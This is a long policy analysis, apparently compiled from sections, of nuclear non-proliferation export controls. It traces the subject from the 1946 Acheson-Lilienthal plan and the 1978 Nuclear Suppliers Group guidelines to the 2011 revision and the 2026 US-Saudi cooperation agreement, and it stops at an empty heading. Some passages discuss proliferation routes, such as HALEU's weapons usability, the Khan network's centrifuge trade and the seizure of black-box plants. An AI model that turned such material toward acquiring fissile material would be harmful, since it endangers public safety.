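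The IAEA's present rules would have excluded both India and Iran. India had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the Board was already considering Iran's compliance in 2007. The conditions are reasonable for an agency that must avoid helping a weapons programme, but they exclude the governments most likely to fear losing their fuel supply for political reasons. Having more than one possible supplier helped India more than a reserve would have, because France was willing to sell when the United States was not.

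Wealthy countries also worry about dependence. McGoldrick lists doubts about foreign supply among the motives behind Urenco and the enrichment programmes of Japan, Argentina and Brazil. The US nuclear industry depends largely on foreign suppliers of enriched uranium, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. The United States banned imports of Russian LEU in 2024, with waivers available until January 2028, and has awarded one company $900 million to expand domestic enrichment. Other governments can fairly ask why they should rely on the foreign market when the United States is spending money to rely on it less.

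### New reactors that need HALEU

Many new reactor designs need HALEU, which can be much closer to weapons-grade than ordinary fuel. Enriching it the rest of the way can take only about a third as much work as ordinary fuel would. This matters mainly in countries with enrichment plants, since others could not do the remaining enrichment.

Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued more broadly in *Science* that much HALEU could be used in a weapon without further enrichment. If they are right, a country with neither step could receive weapons-usable uranium in an ordinary fuel delivery. Withholding enrichment would then no longer be enough to keep a country with nuclear power from getting bomb material.

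In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission judged that uranium enriched to below 10% could not be used in a weapon in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% could be if there was enough of it. The commission allowed exports of research-reactor fuel enriched up to 20%, but only in small quantities. Later US security rules exempted all uranium below 20%, whatever the quantity, for reasons that remain classified. Kemp and colleagues argue that this exemption made sense only while HALEU was rare. Some planned power reactors would each hold several tonnes of it.

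They recommended a new government study with independent review and suggested that, on present evidence, power-reactor fuel be limited to less than 10% or 12% uranium-235. If operators used higher enrichments, they said, large quantities should receive the same physical protection as HEU and plutonium. Current rules are designed to detect theft of HALEU early, but to prevent theft of HEU.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years without evidence of attempted diversion. It argued that IAEA safeguards already addressed the risk, that weapons design was harder than the article implied, and that any new limit should come from international agreement. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also found the article unconvincing.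 They wanted the limit to be set by weighing proliferation risks against the reactors' benefits, and thought the article had neglected the drawbacks of a lower limit.

The record of research reactors is weak evidence about power reactors that would hold far more fuel. The objection about cost is stronger, because enrichment below 10% would rule out or impair some designs. But that objection is about where to set the limit. It doesn't address whether the material is usable in a weapon, which outsiders cannot settle without classified data. In January 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, was "finalizing plans" to commission a study from the National Academies, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

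It is also harder to guarantee a supply of HALEU. GAO describes American production capacity as very limited and warns that supply may not meet near-term demand, despite $1.8 billion in federal awards. The IAEA's bank cannot make up a shortfall, because it stocks uranium for ordinary light-water reactors.

### Recycling returns to American policy

President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely in 1977, so for decades the United States could point to its own example when it asked other countries not to reprocess. The current administration wants to develop reprocessing. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and waste disposal. The department named five candidate states in July and announced on 1 December that it was drafting host agreements with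 Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma.

Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026) reported the next day that none of those agreements was final. The department had first hoped to open some facilities in 2027, but its December announcement gave no timetable. Congress must also approve a new site for nuclear waste before any campus can go ahead, according to KPCW's *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus* (2026).

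The House of Representatives passed a bill on 9 November 2026 to ease the licensing of some reprocessing plants. The bill covers processes that do not separate plutonium from the other elements heavier than uranium, according to Headwaters Wire's *House passes bill excluding some spent fuel reprocessing from production facility definition* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills* says regulators could then license these plants as they do other fuel facilities. A Senate committee had advanced its own version in October 2025, but the change was not yet law.

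Keeping plutonium mixed with other heavy elements makes it less convenient to use in a weapon but does not replace the protection that fission products give used fuel. McGoldrick judged that some supposedly proliferation-resistant fuel cycles offered "only very modest barriers" compared with conventional methods.

The administration is also offering companies surplus plutonium for reactor fuel, about 19.7 tonnes according to This Week in Energy's *8 Big Wins for Nuclear in the Trump Administration’s First Year*. That is about 2,460 significant quantities. The plutonium is already separated, so companies could use it without a new reprocessing plant. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in June that negotiations with industry had reached an advanced stage.

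A think-tank report from April 2026, described in POWER's *Nuclear Recycling Has Reached a Prime Moment*, argues that the economics, waste management and proliferation risks of recycling spent fuel have all changed enough to justify a national commitment. Its lead author directs fuel-cycle technology at Oklo, a company designing a commercial recycling plant in Tennessee, so the report's economic claims need independent confirmation. In early December the United States still had no commercial recycling, but the plans for it already weaken the US argument that a modern nuclear industry can do without reprocessing, at a time when South Korea wants more freedom to enrich and reprocess fuel itself.

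## How did suppliers come to single them out between 1946 and 1978?

Early American planners considered far more of the fuel cycle dangerous than suppliers do now. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to consider the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired its five consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) classified nuclear activities by what a plant could physically do, so that safety would not depend on the intentions of whoever ran it.

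The consultants considered an activity dangerous if it solved any of a bomb-maker's three problems: obtaining raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and making a weapon from it. A plant counted as dangerous even if it would need "subtle alterations" before it could be used this way. The dangerous list included not only enrichment and plutonium separation but also uranium mining and refining, plutonium-producing reactors and research on atomic explosives. The safe list covered radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors and, more doubtfully, power reactors running on denatured fuel. The consultants estimated that a state that seized the fuel of one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

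The consultants proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. They rejected letting nations run dangerous plants under inspection, calling the chances of security under such a system "hopeless". They also rejected a monopoly on all nuclear work, because its restrictions would irritate people and might cost the scheme their support. They expected even the limited monopoly to produce about half of all nuclear power, because safe reactors would depend on material made in dangerous ones. They warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed" as technology changes.

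Governments never created the Authority, and the United States kept nuclear technology secret until President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based largely on British archives, describes how declassification and exports followed. Reactors, which the 1946 plan would have placed largely under international control, went on sale. In one of the first major transfers, Canada supplied India with a research reactor without IAEA safeguards, partly because the two governments agreed the deal before the IAEA existed. When India then sought a power reactor, the United States brought Western suppliers together to coordinate their policies. France insisted on judging exports case by case, and the group never produced a common system of controls.

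### The gap in the treaty's export rules

Article III.2 of the NPT forbids parties to supply non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless IAEA safeguards apply to the material. The treaty does not define that equipment. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen exporting countries met informally in Vienna to agree on a definition. The group became known as the Zangger Committee, after the Swiss professor who led it, Claude Zangger. According to an official history in CNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2010), its list became known as the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The IAEA published the list in September 1974. The committee's decisions had no force in international law, and each member applied them through its own export laws.

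The committee's rules specified what conditions a supplier should attach to a sale, but not whether to make the sale. A company could sell a reprocessing plant to any country that would let inspectors monitor it. The rules covered equipment but not technology, so a buyer outside the treaty could learn from an imported plant, build a second one with its own components, and keep inspectors out of the second plant.

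France had refused to sign the NPT and did not belong to the committee. American officials feared that other exporters would ignore the list if France undercut them. Charles Van Doren, one of those officials, later told the British that tying the list to the treaty had made it unacceptable to France.

Even a country that complied fully with the treaty could buy a reprocessing plant, declare it, admit inspectors and build up a store of separated plutonium. If it then decided to make a weapon, it might need only weeks to turn the plutonium into bomb components, so other governments would have little time to act on an inspector's warning. IAEA safeguards can show that the plutonium is still in the store, but they do not make it any harder to use in a weapon. This is the main argument for controlling the plants themselves as well as inspecting them, and it resembles the consultants' reasoning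 in 1946. Buying a plant does not prove that a government intends to build a bomb, and governments that wanted plutonium as fuel resented being suspected of it.

### India's test and the European sales

In March 1974 an American government committee proposed talks with other suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Two months later India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that Kissinger, then Secretary of State, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards in India had been "lousy" too. He wanted other exporters to help prevent another such explosion, and chose a small, discreet meeting of the most advanced ones over a large public conference.

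The most worrying sales came from American allies. In 1975, West Germany was arranging to supply Brazil with nuclear technology that included sensitive parts of the fuel cycle, under safeguards that American officials thought were too loose. France had arranged to supply reprocessing technology to Pakistan and South Korea. All three sales could satisfy the existing rules if inspectors had access to the plants.

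Competition made it hard for any supplier to refuse such a sale alone. The United States had once dominated the nuclear market, but by 1976 it supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports, according to President Ford's *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976). Ford said he had been concerned since 1974 that some suppliers would relax their conditions to win orders. If one country refused to sell a reprocessing plant, a competitor could sell one and perhaps win the reactor contract too.

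### The London talks

The United States sent its proposals to Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany in late 1974. They contained five points:

- Suppliers would require assurances of peaceful use.
- IAEA safeguards would cover nuclear exports.
- Suppliers would apply "special restraint" to weapons-grade material and to enrichment and reprocessing technology.
- Buyers would protect nuclear material and plants physically.
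- Suppliers might set stringent conditions for sensitive exports to unstable countries or regions.

France's agreement was essential, because West Germany would not join without it and Japan was unlikely to. French officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, but also feared that France would look like a renegade if it stayed away. Kissinger brought France into the talks by assuring them that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave signed contracts alone. But these terms also gave France a veto and protected sales it had already agreed to.

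The seven countries first met in London in April 1975, and the group became known as the London Club and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed fairly easily on peaceful-use assurances, physical protection, conditions for re-export, and IAEA safeguards on the exported items. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council*, addressed to Kissinger, reports that the only considerable differences were over enrichment and reprocessing. The American negotiators had wanted a buyer of either technology to accept IAEA safeguards on its entire fuel cycle and make a general commitment to non-proliferation. France refused, West Germany generally supported France, and the other participants would not accept stricter conditions than France would.

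American officials then drafted four conditions for sensitive exports that they thought France might accept:

- The supplier and the buyer would agree on where nuclear material could be reprocessed and stored.
- The buyer would need the supplier's written consent to enrich material to weapons grade.
- Plants would have multinational owners, and the supplier would take part in their management and technical operation.
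- Any copy of a plant would come under the same restrictions as the original.

Elliott and Lodal noted that the United States was seeking similar terms in its own nuclear agreement with Iran and hoped to use them as a model.

The argument over a buyer's other facilities continued through the summer. Canada wanted what it called "full-scope safeguards", meaning IAEA safeguards on everything nuclear in the buying country. French officials said this would amount to imposing the NPT on countries that had rejected it, as France had. They called the idea "alien to [their] philosophy" and proposed to require IAEA safeguards only on exported plants and the material those plants produced. Their proposal would not have covered a plant that a buyer built with its own technology and supplied with its own uranium. According to Stewart, British officials believed in September that four of the seven countries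 favoured full-scope safeguards and that two more would follow if France agreed.

The French were more receptive to controls on copied plants. *Page 16 from FCO 66751*, a British record of their talks with the Americans that an online archive published in 2023, notes French interest in applying safeguards to later plants based on supplied technology. The final text included this idea. French officials also accepted the idea of encouraging multinational plants but opposed a general non-proliferation commitment and were wary of special rules for unstable regions.

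In September 1975 the American negotiators considered holding out for a stricter agreement. Elliott and Lodal advised Kissinger that the likely agreement would still permit the West German sale to Brazil and the French sales to South Korea and Pakistan, and they expected considerable public criticism. But they thought the United States had too little leverage to change French and German policy. Its strongest potential leverage was special nuclear assistance to France, much of which Ford had already promised. Trying to isolate France would also have broken the assurances that had brought it to the London talks, and might have ended the talks.

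The seven countries agreed on their guidelines that November. Several opposed an American proposal to require supplier involvement in enrichment and reprocessing plants, so it became a recommendation. France agreed only to consider full-scope IAEA safeguards again later. The American official George Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent countries from developing weapons technology on their own.

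The talks also affected decisions beyond the written guidelines. *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum of the National Security Council* says France had reportedly decided not to export reprocessing technology in future, apparently reversing its planned sale to South Korea. Ford welcomed South Korea's decision to forgo reprocessing in October 1976. Stewart reports that the next American administration gave priority to persuading France to cancel the Pakistani plant. American officials pressed both sellers and buyers, and had some success in stopping individual sales that the guidelines would have allowed.

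### What the 1978 guidelines required

The group grew to fifteen countries and agreed in September 1977 to publish its rules, partly to answer complaints about a secret cartel. The IAEA circulated them in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export*. The trigger list in that document covers much more than the two sensitive steps. It includes nuclear material above small quantities, reactors and their main components, heavy water and pure graphite, fuel fabrication plants, reprocessing plants, enrichment equipment and heavy-water plants.

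A supplier could sell anything on the list if the buyer promised not to use it for any nuclear explosive, protected it physically and accepted IAEA safeguards on it. The buyer also had to obtain the same assurances from anyone it passed the item on to. Because the promise covered "any nuclear explosive", a buyer could not justify an explosion by calling it peaceful, as India had.

The special clauses are narrower. Under paragraph 7, suppliers should "exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive facilities, technology and weapons-usable material. If they transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology, they should encourage the buyer to accept supplier involvement or multinational participation instead of building a purely national plant. The text does not define restraint, name countries that should not receive the technology or prohibit any sales. Suppliers rewrote this clause in 2011.

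Paragraph 8 applies only to enrichment. A buyer must agree not to design or operate the plant, or any plant based on its technology, to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent. The limit is clear and inspectors can check it, but it is generous, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time the uranium reaches 20%.

Paragraph 6 requires IAEA safeguards on enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants that use transferred technology, even if the buyer makes all the equipment itself. Because a government could deny having copied a plant, the guidelines presume for at least 20 years that any plant of the same type as the imported one is a copy. If an imported centrifuge plant began operating in 1980, every centrifuge plant that the buyer started up before 2000 would count as a copy, whatever the buyer said about its origin.

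That presumption covers only plants of the same type. If a country had imported a jet-nozzle plant, the presumption would not apply to a centrifuge plant there, because the two separate isotopes by different processes. The supplier could still try to show that the buyer had used transferred technology. The guidelines also define technology as unpublished technical data "in physical form". Drawings and manuals fit this definition easily, but an engineer's experience of working in a plant does not.

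Other clauses cover what the buyer does after the sale. The supplier must consent before the buyer passes on a sensitive plant, its technology or weapons-usable material. Suppliers should also seek a say in the reprocessing and storage of such material, but only when this is "appropriate and practicable". The corresponding American condition of 1975 was stronger because it called for mutual agreement without that qualification.

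The guidelines treat much of the fuel cycle less strictly than the consultants did in 1946:

| Activity | *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946 | INFCIRC/254, 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining and refining | Dangerous: international monopoly | IAEA safeguards on exports of natural uranium from 500 kg a year to one country |
| Enrichment | Dangerous: international monopoly | Restraint, IAEA safeguards on copies, 20% limit |
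| Reactors that make plutonium | Dangerous: international monopoly | Sale permitted with IAEA safeguards |
| Reprocessing | Dangerous: international monopoly | Restraint, IAEA safeguards on copies |
| Small research reactors | Safe | Sale permitted with IAEA safeguards, except for the very smallest |
| Radioactive tracers | Safe | Not on the trigger list |

The 1946 plan would have controlled every stage that helped make bomb material. By the 1970s many countries already had reactors or were planning them, and the treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear energy. Suppliers could no longer withhold everything on the 1946 list, so they concentrated on the plants that turn ordinary material or used fuel into material usable in a bomb. The choice was technically sound, but it also suited countries that wanted to keep selling reactors.

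In their covering letters, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland said they could not yet fully apply the technology rules because they lacked the necessary laws. Italy said the guidelines could not reduce its rights under Article IV of the NPT. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland wanted IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. Canada and the United States had wanted this too, but the guidelines required unanimous consent for any change. The list also left out dual-use equipment, ordinary industrial goods that can also serve a nuclear plant.

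### Ford and Carter turn against reprocessing

American planners had long assumed that commercial reprocessing would go ahead at home, so it was awkward to tell other countries that they did not need it. Ford's advisers gave him a way to resolve this by describing reprocessing, in a paper published by the State Department, as "useful but not crucial" to nuclear power for at least the next 10 to 20 years.

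On 28 October 1976 Ford announced that the United States would no longer regard reprocessing as a "necessary and inevitable" part of the fuel cycle. He delayed its commercial use at home until there was good reason to believe that other countries could control the risks. He also asked all nations to avoid exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years and urged suppliers to offer fuel services instead. When American diplomats sought support for a lasting policy of restraint, most London Club members responded well, but West Germany was uncomfortable because of its agreement with Brazil.

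Ford offered fuel but acknowledged in the same statement that American enrichment plants had been fully booked since mid-1974. He asked Congress for authority to expand them. Until they were expanded, a country that gave up enrichment had no assurance that the United States could supply its fuel.

President Carter took a firmer line on 7 April 1977, deferring commercial reprocessing indefinitely. According to a text held by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, he also refused federal encouragement or money to complete a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. He postponed commercial breeder reactors, continued the embargo on enrichment and reprocessing exports, and planned to guarantee fuel deliveries to foreign customers. He had opposed reprocessing since early in his election campaign, partly to win over environmentalists, according to *The Carter Administration and the Evolution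 of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy* (2002).

An essay published by PBS, the American public broadcaster, contrasts Ford's policy with Carter's, which it criticises. Ford had left room to open Barnwell once regulators had settled the licensing and safeguards issues. Carter argued that no country needed reprocessing for the foreseeable future and hoped that others would follow the American example. A supplier that postpones reprocessing because of its risks can still treat it as a valuable technology for trusted countries, but Carter's claim that nobody needed it challenged the plans of allies such as France, Britain and Japan, which continued with reprocessing.

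Neither president could set the same example on enrichment. American reactors needed enriched uranium, and both presidents wanted to expand American enrichment capacity so that foreign customers would not need their own. The United States could therefore ask other countries to join it in doing without reprocessing, but on enrichment it was asking them to depend on American plants.

Carter also sought full-scope IAEA safeguards in the London Club. France and West Germany still objected, and French officials talked of leaving because the group had "fully achieved" its purpose. American diplomats persuaded France to stay, but the group stopped meeting in 1978.

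### The international fuel cycle evaluation

Carter had proposed an international study of fuel cycles that would be less useful to bomb-makers. Forty countries and four international organisations launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation in Washington in October 1977 (INFCE, 1980). Over two years, 519 experts from 46 countries took part in 61 meetings of its eight working groups (Donnelly, 1980). Suppliers and customers could debate the technology together, which the London Club had not allowed.

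The results gave the United States some support. An American government assessment, *INFCE Status Report* (1979), lists the gains that officials expected from the conclusions:

- Recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors had only marginal economic advantages.
- Countries could dispose of used fuel without reprocessing it, and reprocessing offered no advantage in waste disposal.
- Developing countries had less need for reprocessing and breeder reactors than some had claimed.
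- Research reactors should use less highly enriched fuel.

These findings supported Ford's view that nuclear power could expand without reprocessing, at least for a time. The same assessment also recorded losses, including forecasts of nuclear growth that American officials considered grossly exaggerated. Faster growth would use up uranium sooner and so strengthen the case for plutonium fuel.

The participants did not agree to give up either technology. In their final communiqué of February 1980, quoted by the IAEA Bulletin, they said they had found technical, legal and institutional ways to make nuclear supplies more secure while reducing the risk of proliferation. Donnelly concluded that the evaluation's recommendations diverged from American policy. Supporters of reprocessing soon cited the evaluation's report as evidence that the United States had changed its position, but Hanrahan (1980),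 in *Summary of INFCE Overview Report*, told America's nuclear regulators that this was a misreading. The evaluation had strengthened the economic case against reprocessing, but countries that wanted plutonium for breeder reactors or greater fuel independence still had reasons to pursue it.

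## How well has restraint on transfers held since 1978?

Suppliers have mostly kept their 1978 promise of restraint, yet several countries have acquired enrichment or reprocessing. Viski (2012), in *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, found no country that had gained either capability through open imports since the suppliers formed their group. The few open transfers went to countries that already had one of the two technologies. Other governments bought ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses, falsified export papers, worked through third parties, recruited scientists or cooperated secretly with another state. The United States pressed hardest for restraint, but in July 2026 it signed an agreement that could lead to an American-built enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia.

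### How countries acquired the technology

The table sorts the main cases since 1978 by the route that mattered most. The routes overlap because countries that relied on their own engineers usually bought some parts abroad.

| Route | Countries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sale | Brazil (West German enrichment equipment) | The process never reached commercial production |
| Illicit purchase | Pakistan, Iran and North Korea (enrichment) | Working plants |
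| Illicit purchase | Iraq and Libya (enrichment) | Neither made enough enriched uranium for a bomb before its programme ended |
| Own development | Argentina, Brazil and India (enrichment), North Korea (reprocessing) | Working plants |

Brazil slightly complicates Viski's finding. West Germany did deliver enrichment equipment to Brazil under the 1975 agreement that had worried American officials, but the equipment used a jet-nozzle process that consumed too much electricity to be practical. The Brazilian navy developed centrifuges separately, and Brazil's present enrichment plant uses them.

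The most damaging transfers came from a private network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, and he took centrifuge designs home. Pakistan used them to build an enrichment plant, buying many of the parts from European firms. Khan and his associates later sold centrifuge designs and components to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which renounced its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February.

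The suppliers' guidelines did little to stop this trade. Neither Pakistan nor Malaysia, where a factory had made many of the parts bound for Libya, was a member of the group. Khan's customers didn't need a licensed plant because they could buy drawings and components and assemble the centrifuges themselves. The guidelines also came too late to protect the designs, which a Urenco contractor had already lost.

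After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme that relied partly on imports outside the trigger list. Suppliers responded in 1992 with a second list, covering dual-use goods. They also agreed to make major nuclear sales only to buyers that accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities, a condition France and West Germany had resisted in the 1970s.

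It is hard to say how much of the record is due to the guidelines, because few countries without the technology have asked to buy it openly, and enrichment companies have commercial reasons to keep their designs secret. The best evidence that restraint mattered remains France's abandoned sales of reprocessing plants in the 1970s to Pakistan and to South Korea, which still has no such plant.

Viski makes the modest claim that export controls make a determined government use more time and resources. Her example of North Korea is less convincing. North Korea modernised a research reactor that the Soviet Union had supplied in the 1960s and used it as a model for its own reactors. Viski argues that limits on enrichment and reprocessing transfers would have made the North Korean weapons programme far harder, but the guidelines would have allowed the Soviet Union to sell the reactor under IAEA safeguards.

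### What suppliers wanted from a new rule

The discovery of Khan's network gave the United States a reason to seek a stricter rule. In February 2004 President George W. Bush asked suppliers to refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have "full-scale, functioning" plants. The 1978 guidelines left the decision to each supplier's judgement, and Bush's proposal would have replaced that with a fixed rule based on which countries already had such plants.

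The line was simple to apply but hard to reconcile with the NPT's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It would have permanently excluded countries with perfect records because they had started late. Several of those countries were members of the suppliers' group, whose decisions require consensus. Canada, a major uranium producer, wanted to keep the option of enriching what it mined. France favoured a list of criteria that any country could in principle meet, and the United States eventually accepted this approach.

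The members then argued about the criteria. Brazil and Argentina would not accept the Additional Protocol as an absolute condition, since neither had one. The protocol gives the IAEA wider information and access so that it can look for undeclared activities. Turkey objected to subjective tests, such as whether a sale might unsettle a region, because a supplier could use them to refuse a Middle Eastern country that met every other condition. Canada resisted a requirement that buyers have no access to the technology in any future enrichment plant, because this could have kept it from developing a new process with a partner.

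Viski doubts the danger that the United States cited, because no member of the group had ever completed such a transfer to a newcomer. A rule on licensed sales would not have stopped Khan. But she notes that a state could lawfully import a plant, learn to run it and then withdraw from the treaty. North Korea withdrew in 2003, though it had built up its nuclear programme by other means.

### The 2011 guidelines

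Suppliers announced their agreement on 24 June 2011. The revised paragraph 6 keeps the general call for restraint and adds minimum conditions. A supplier should not authorise a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer meets all of these:

- It belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it.
- It is not the subject of an unresolved IAEA finding that it breached its safeguards agreement.
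- It follows the suppliers' guidelines and has told the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls.
- It has an agreement with the supplier's government that rules out explosive use, provides for permanent IAEA safeguards and restricts resale.
- It has promised the supplier to protect the plant physically to agreed standards.
- It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards.

The first condition in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 guidelines excludes India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the group exempted India from its general safeguards rule, which let India buy foreign reactors, but the 2011 guidelines do not extend that exemption to enrichment and reprocessing.

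According to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that favours tighter controls, a separate clause on inspection requires the buyer to have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. "Pending this", the buyer may implement "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional system of accounting and control approved by the IAEA's Board of Governors. Negotiators wrote the regional exception with Brazil and Argentina in mind, which inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency set up in 1991 that works alongside the IAEA. The words "pending this" imply that this arrangement is temporary, but the clause sets no deadline for replacing it.

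Paragraph 7 applies only to enrichment. It keeps the 20% limit from 1978, and under it suppliers should design plants to make exceeding that limit as difficult as practicable. Suppliers should also use black-box transfer, in which they make the centrifuges, install them as sealed units and withhold the design and manufacturing knowledge. They share only what the buyer needs for safe operation and for regulators. France and the United States both have plants with Urenco-designed centrifuges on such terms, although both already knew how to enrich uranium.

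Canada won an exception for new technology. The black-box provision covers only processes that had enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008. Partners may develop a newer process together and share the knowledge, at least until the process is proven.

Black-box transfer is meant to stop a buyer from copying the machines in a second, secret plant, as Pakistan copied Urenco's designs. It offers less protection against a government that seizes the first plant. That government could expel the foreign operators and try to reconfigure the machines to make highly enriched uranium, though it might struggle to do this, or to replace broken machines, without the makers' help. Black-box transfer also cannot prevent local staff from learning how an enrichment plant is organised and run. A similar rule for reprocessing would achieve little, because the basic chemistry has been public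 for decades.

The guidelines remain voluntary. A supplier that disregards them may face protests from other members, but the group has no power to block a sale or punish the seller.

### The Emirati "gold standard"

The United States can set stricter conditions in its own agreements. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement, known as a "123 agreement", before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel. The law requires IAEA safeguards on the material supplied, among other conditions, but it does not require the buyer to renounce enrichment or reprocessing.

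The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the United States may end cooperation if the Emirates possesses "sensitive nuclear facilities" or engages in enrichment or reprocessing on its territory. American officials and legislators began to call these terms, together with the Additional Protocol, the "gold standard". The Emirates still obtained nuclear power, building four large reactors supplied by a South Korean consortium.

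Few others have followed. Taiwan accepted a binding ban on enrichment and reprocessing in an agreement that took effect in 2014, but Vietnam, whose agreement took effect the same year, said only that it intended to buy fuel on the international market. A government with no plans to enrich uranium may still refuse to give up a right that the treaty gives it, particularly if its neighbours have kept theirs.

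The Emirati negotiators anticipated this problem. Their agreement allows revision if the United States gives a neighbour more permissive terms (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). This clause made the renunciation easier to accept in 2009, but now one concession elsewhere in the Middle East could undo the strictest agreement the United States has there.

### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

American and Saudi officials discussed nuclear cooperation for more than a decade. The talks stalled because Saudi Arabia refused to adopt the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. Its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said in 2023 that the kingdom wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including low-enriched uranium for export. In November 2025 the two governments announced that they had completed negotiations, and the Trump administration told Congress that it would not require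 the protocol.

The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and Prince Abdulaziz signed it on 22 July. It runs for 30 years. The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* reports that it provides for American AP1000 reactors worth tens of billions of dollars.

The U.S.-Saudi agreement requires a two-year joint study of whether an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would be commercially viable. If the study supports the plant, American companies could build and operate it. The Arms Control Association says the terms would permit enrichment up to 20%, the same high limit that suppliers set in 1978. Davenport (2026) writes in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* that the United States has never before supplied enrichment technology under a nuclear cooperation agreement.

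Davenport cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that a negative result would prevent Saudi Arabia from pursuing enrichment for only ten years, after which it could do so alone or with another foreign partner. If the report is correct, the restriction would lapse with two-thirds of the agreement still to run. Two classified side letters may contain more of the terms.

The commercial case for a Saudi enrichment plant looks weak if it serves only the reactors the country has planned. Saudi Arabia's 2017 programme called for two large reactors, each with a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts under the current tender. The two would use about a tenth of the output of Urenco's US plant. Exports could make a larger plant worthwhile, but Saudi Arabia would have to compete with established producers, and an international survey of uranium resources rated its known ore "severely uneconomic" to mine. An honest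 study could well conclude that enrichment isn't justified, so the reported ten-year clause matters more than its place in the agreement suggests.

### Inspections without the Additional Protocol

In place of the protocol, the two governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out. The agency's Board of Governors must approve it before any cooperative nuclear activity begins. Saudi Arabia would have to declare the buildings involved, report relevant imports from the United States and give the agency a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Inspectors could visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already on the site. The agreement provides for snap inspections at the sites it covers, although some press accounts say it lacks them.

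The weakness of the extra measures is that they apply only at sites where American and Saudi organisations work together. The Additional Protocol covers a country's whole programme, including centrifuge workshops and mines that hold no nuclear material of the kind ordinary IAEA safeguards track, and it provides for access to undeclared sites when inspectors find inconsistencies. If Saudi engineers learned enough from an American-built plant to copy parts of it, they would presumably do so somewhere else. The black-box terms are supposed to prevent copying, and the Additional Protocol would help to detect it, but Saudi Arabia might receive the plant without the Additional Protocol in force.

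| | Emirates, 2009 | Suppliers' guidelines, 2011 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Sale permitted if the buyer meets the criteria | Possible, depending on a two-year study |
| Reprocessing | Renounced | Sale permitted if the buyer meets the criteria | Not renounced |
| Additional Protocol | Required | Required, or an approved arrangement "pending this" | Not required |

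It is debatable whether a transfer on these terms would violate the 2011 guidelines. American officials could argue that the bilateral arrangement is an "appropriate" safeguards agreement because the IAEA would implement it and the Board would have to approve it. But that exception applies to countries moving toward an Additional Protocol, and Saudi Arabia has not committed to adopting one. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration's unclassified proliferation assessment does not discuss the guidelines' requirement.

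### The arguments over the Saudi agreement

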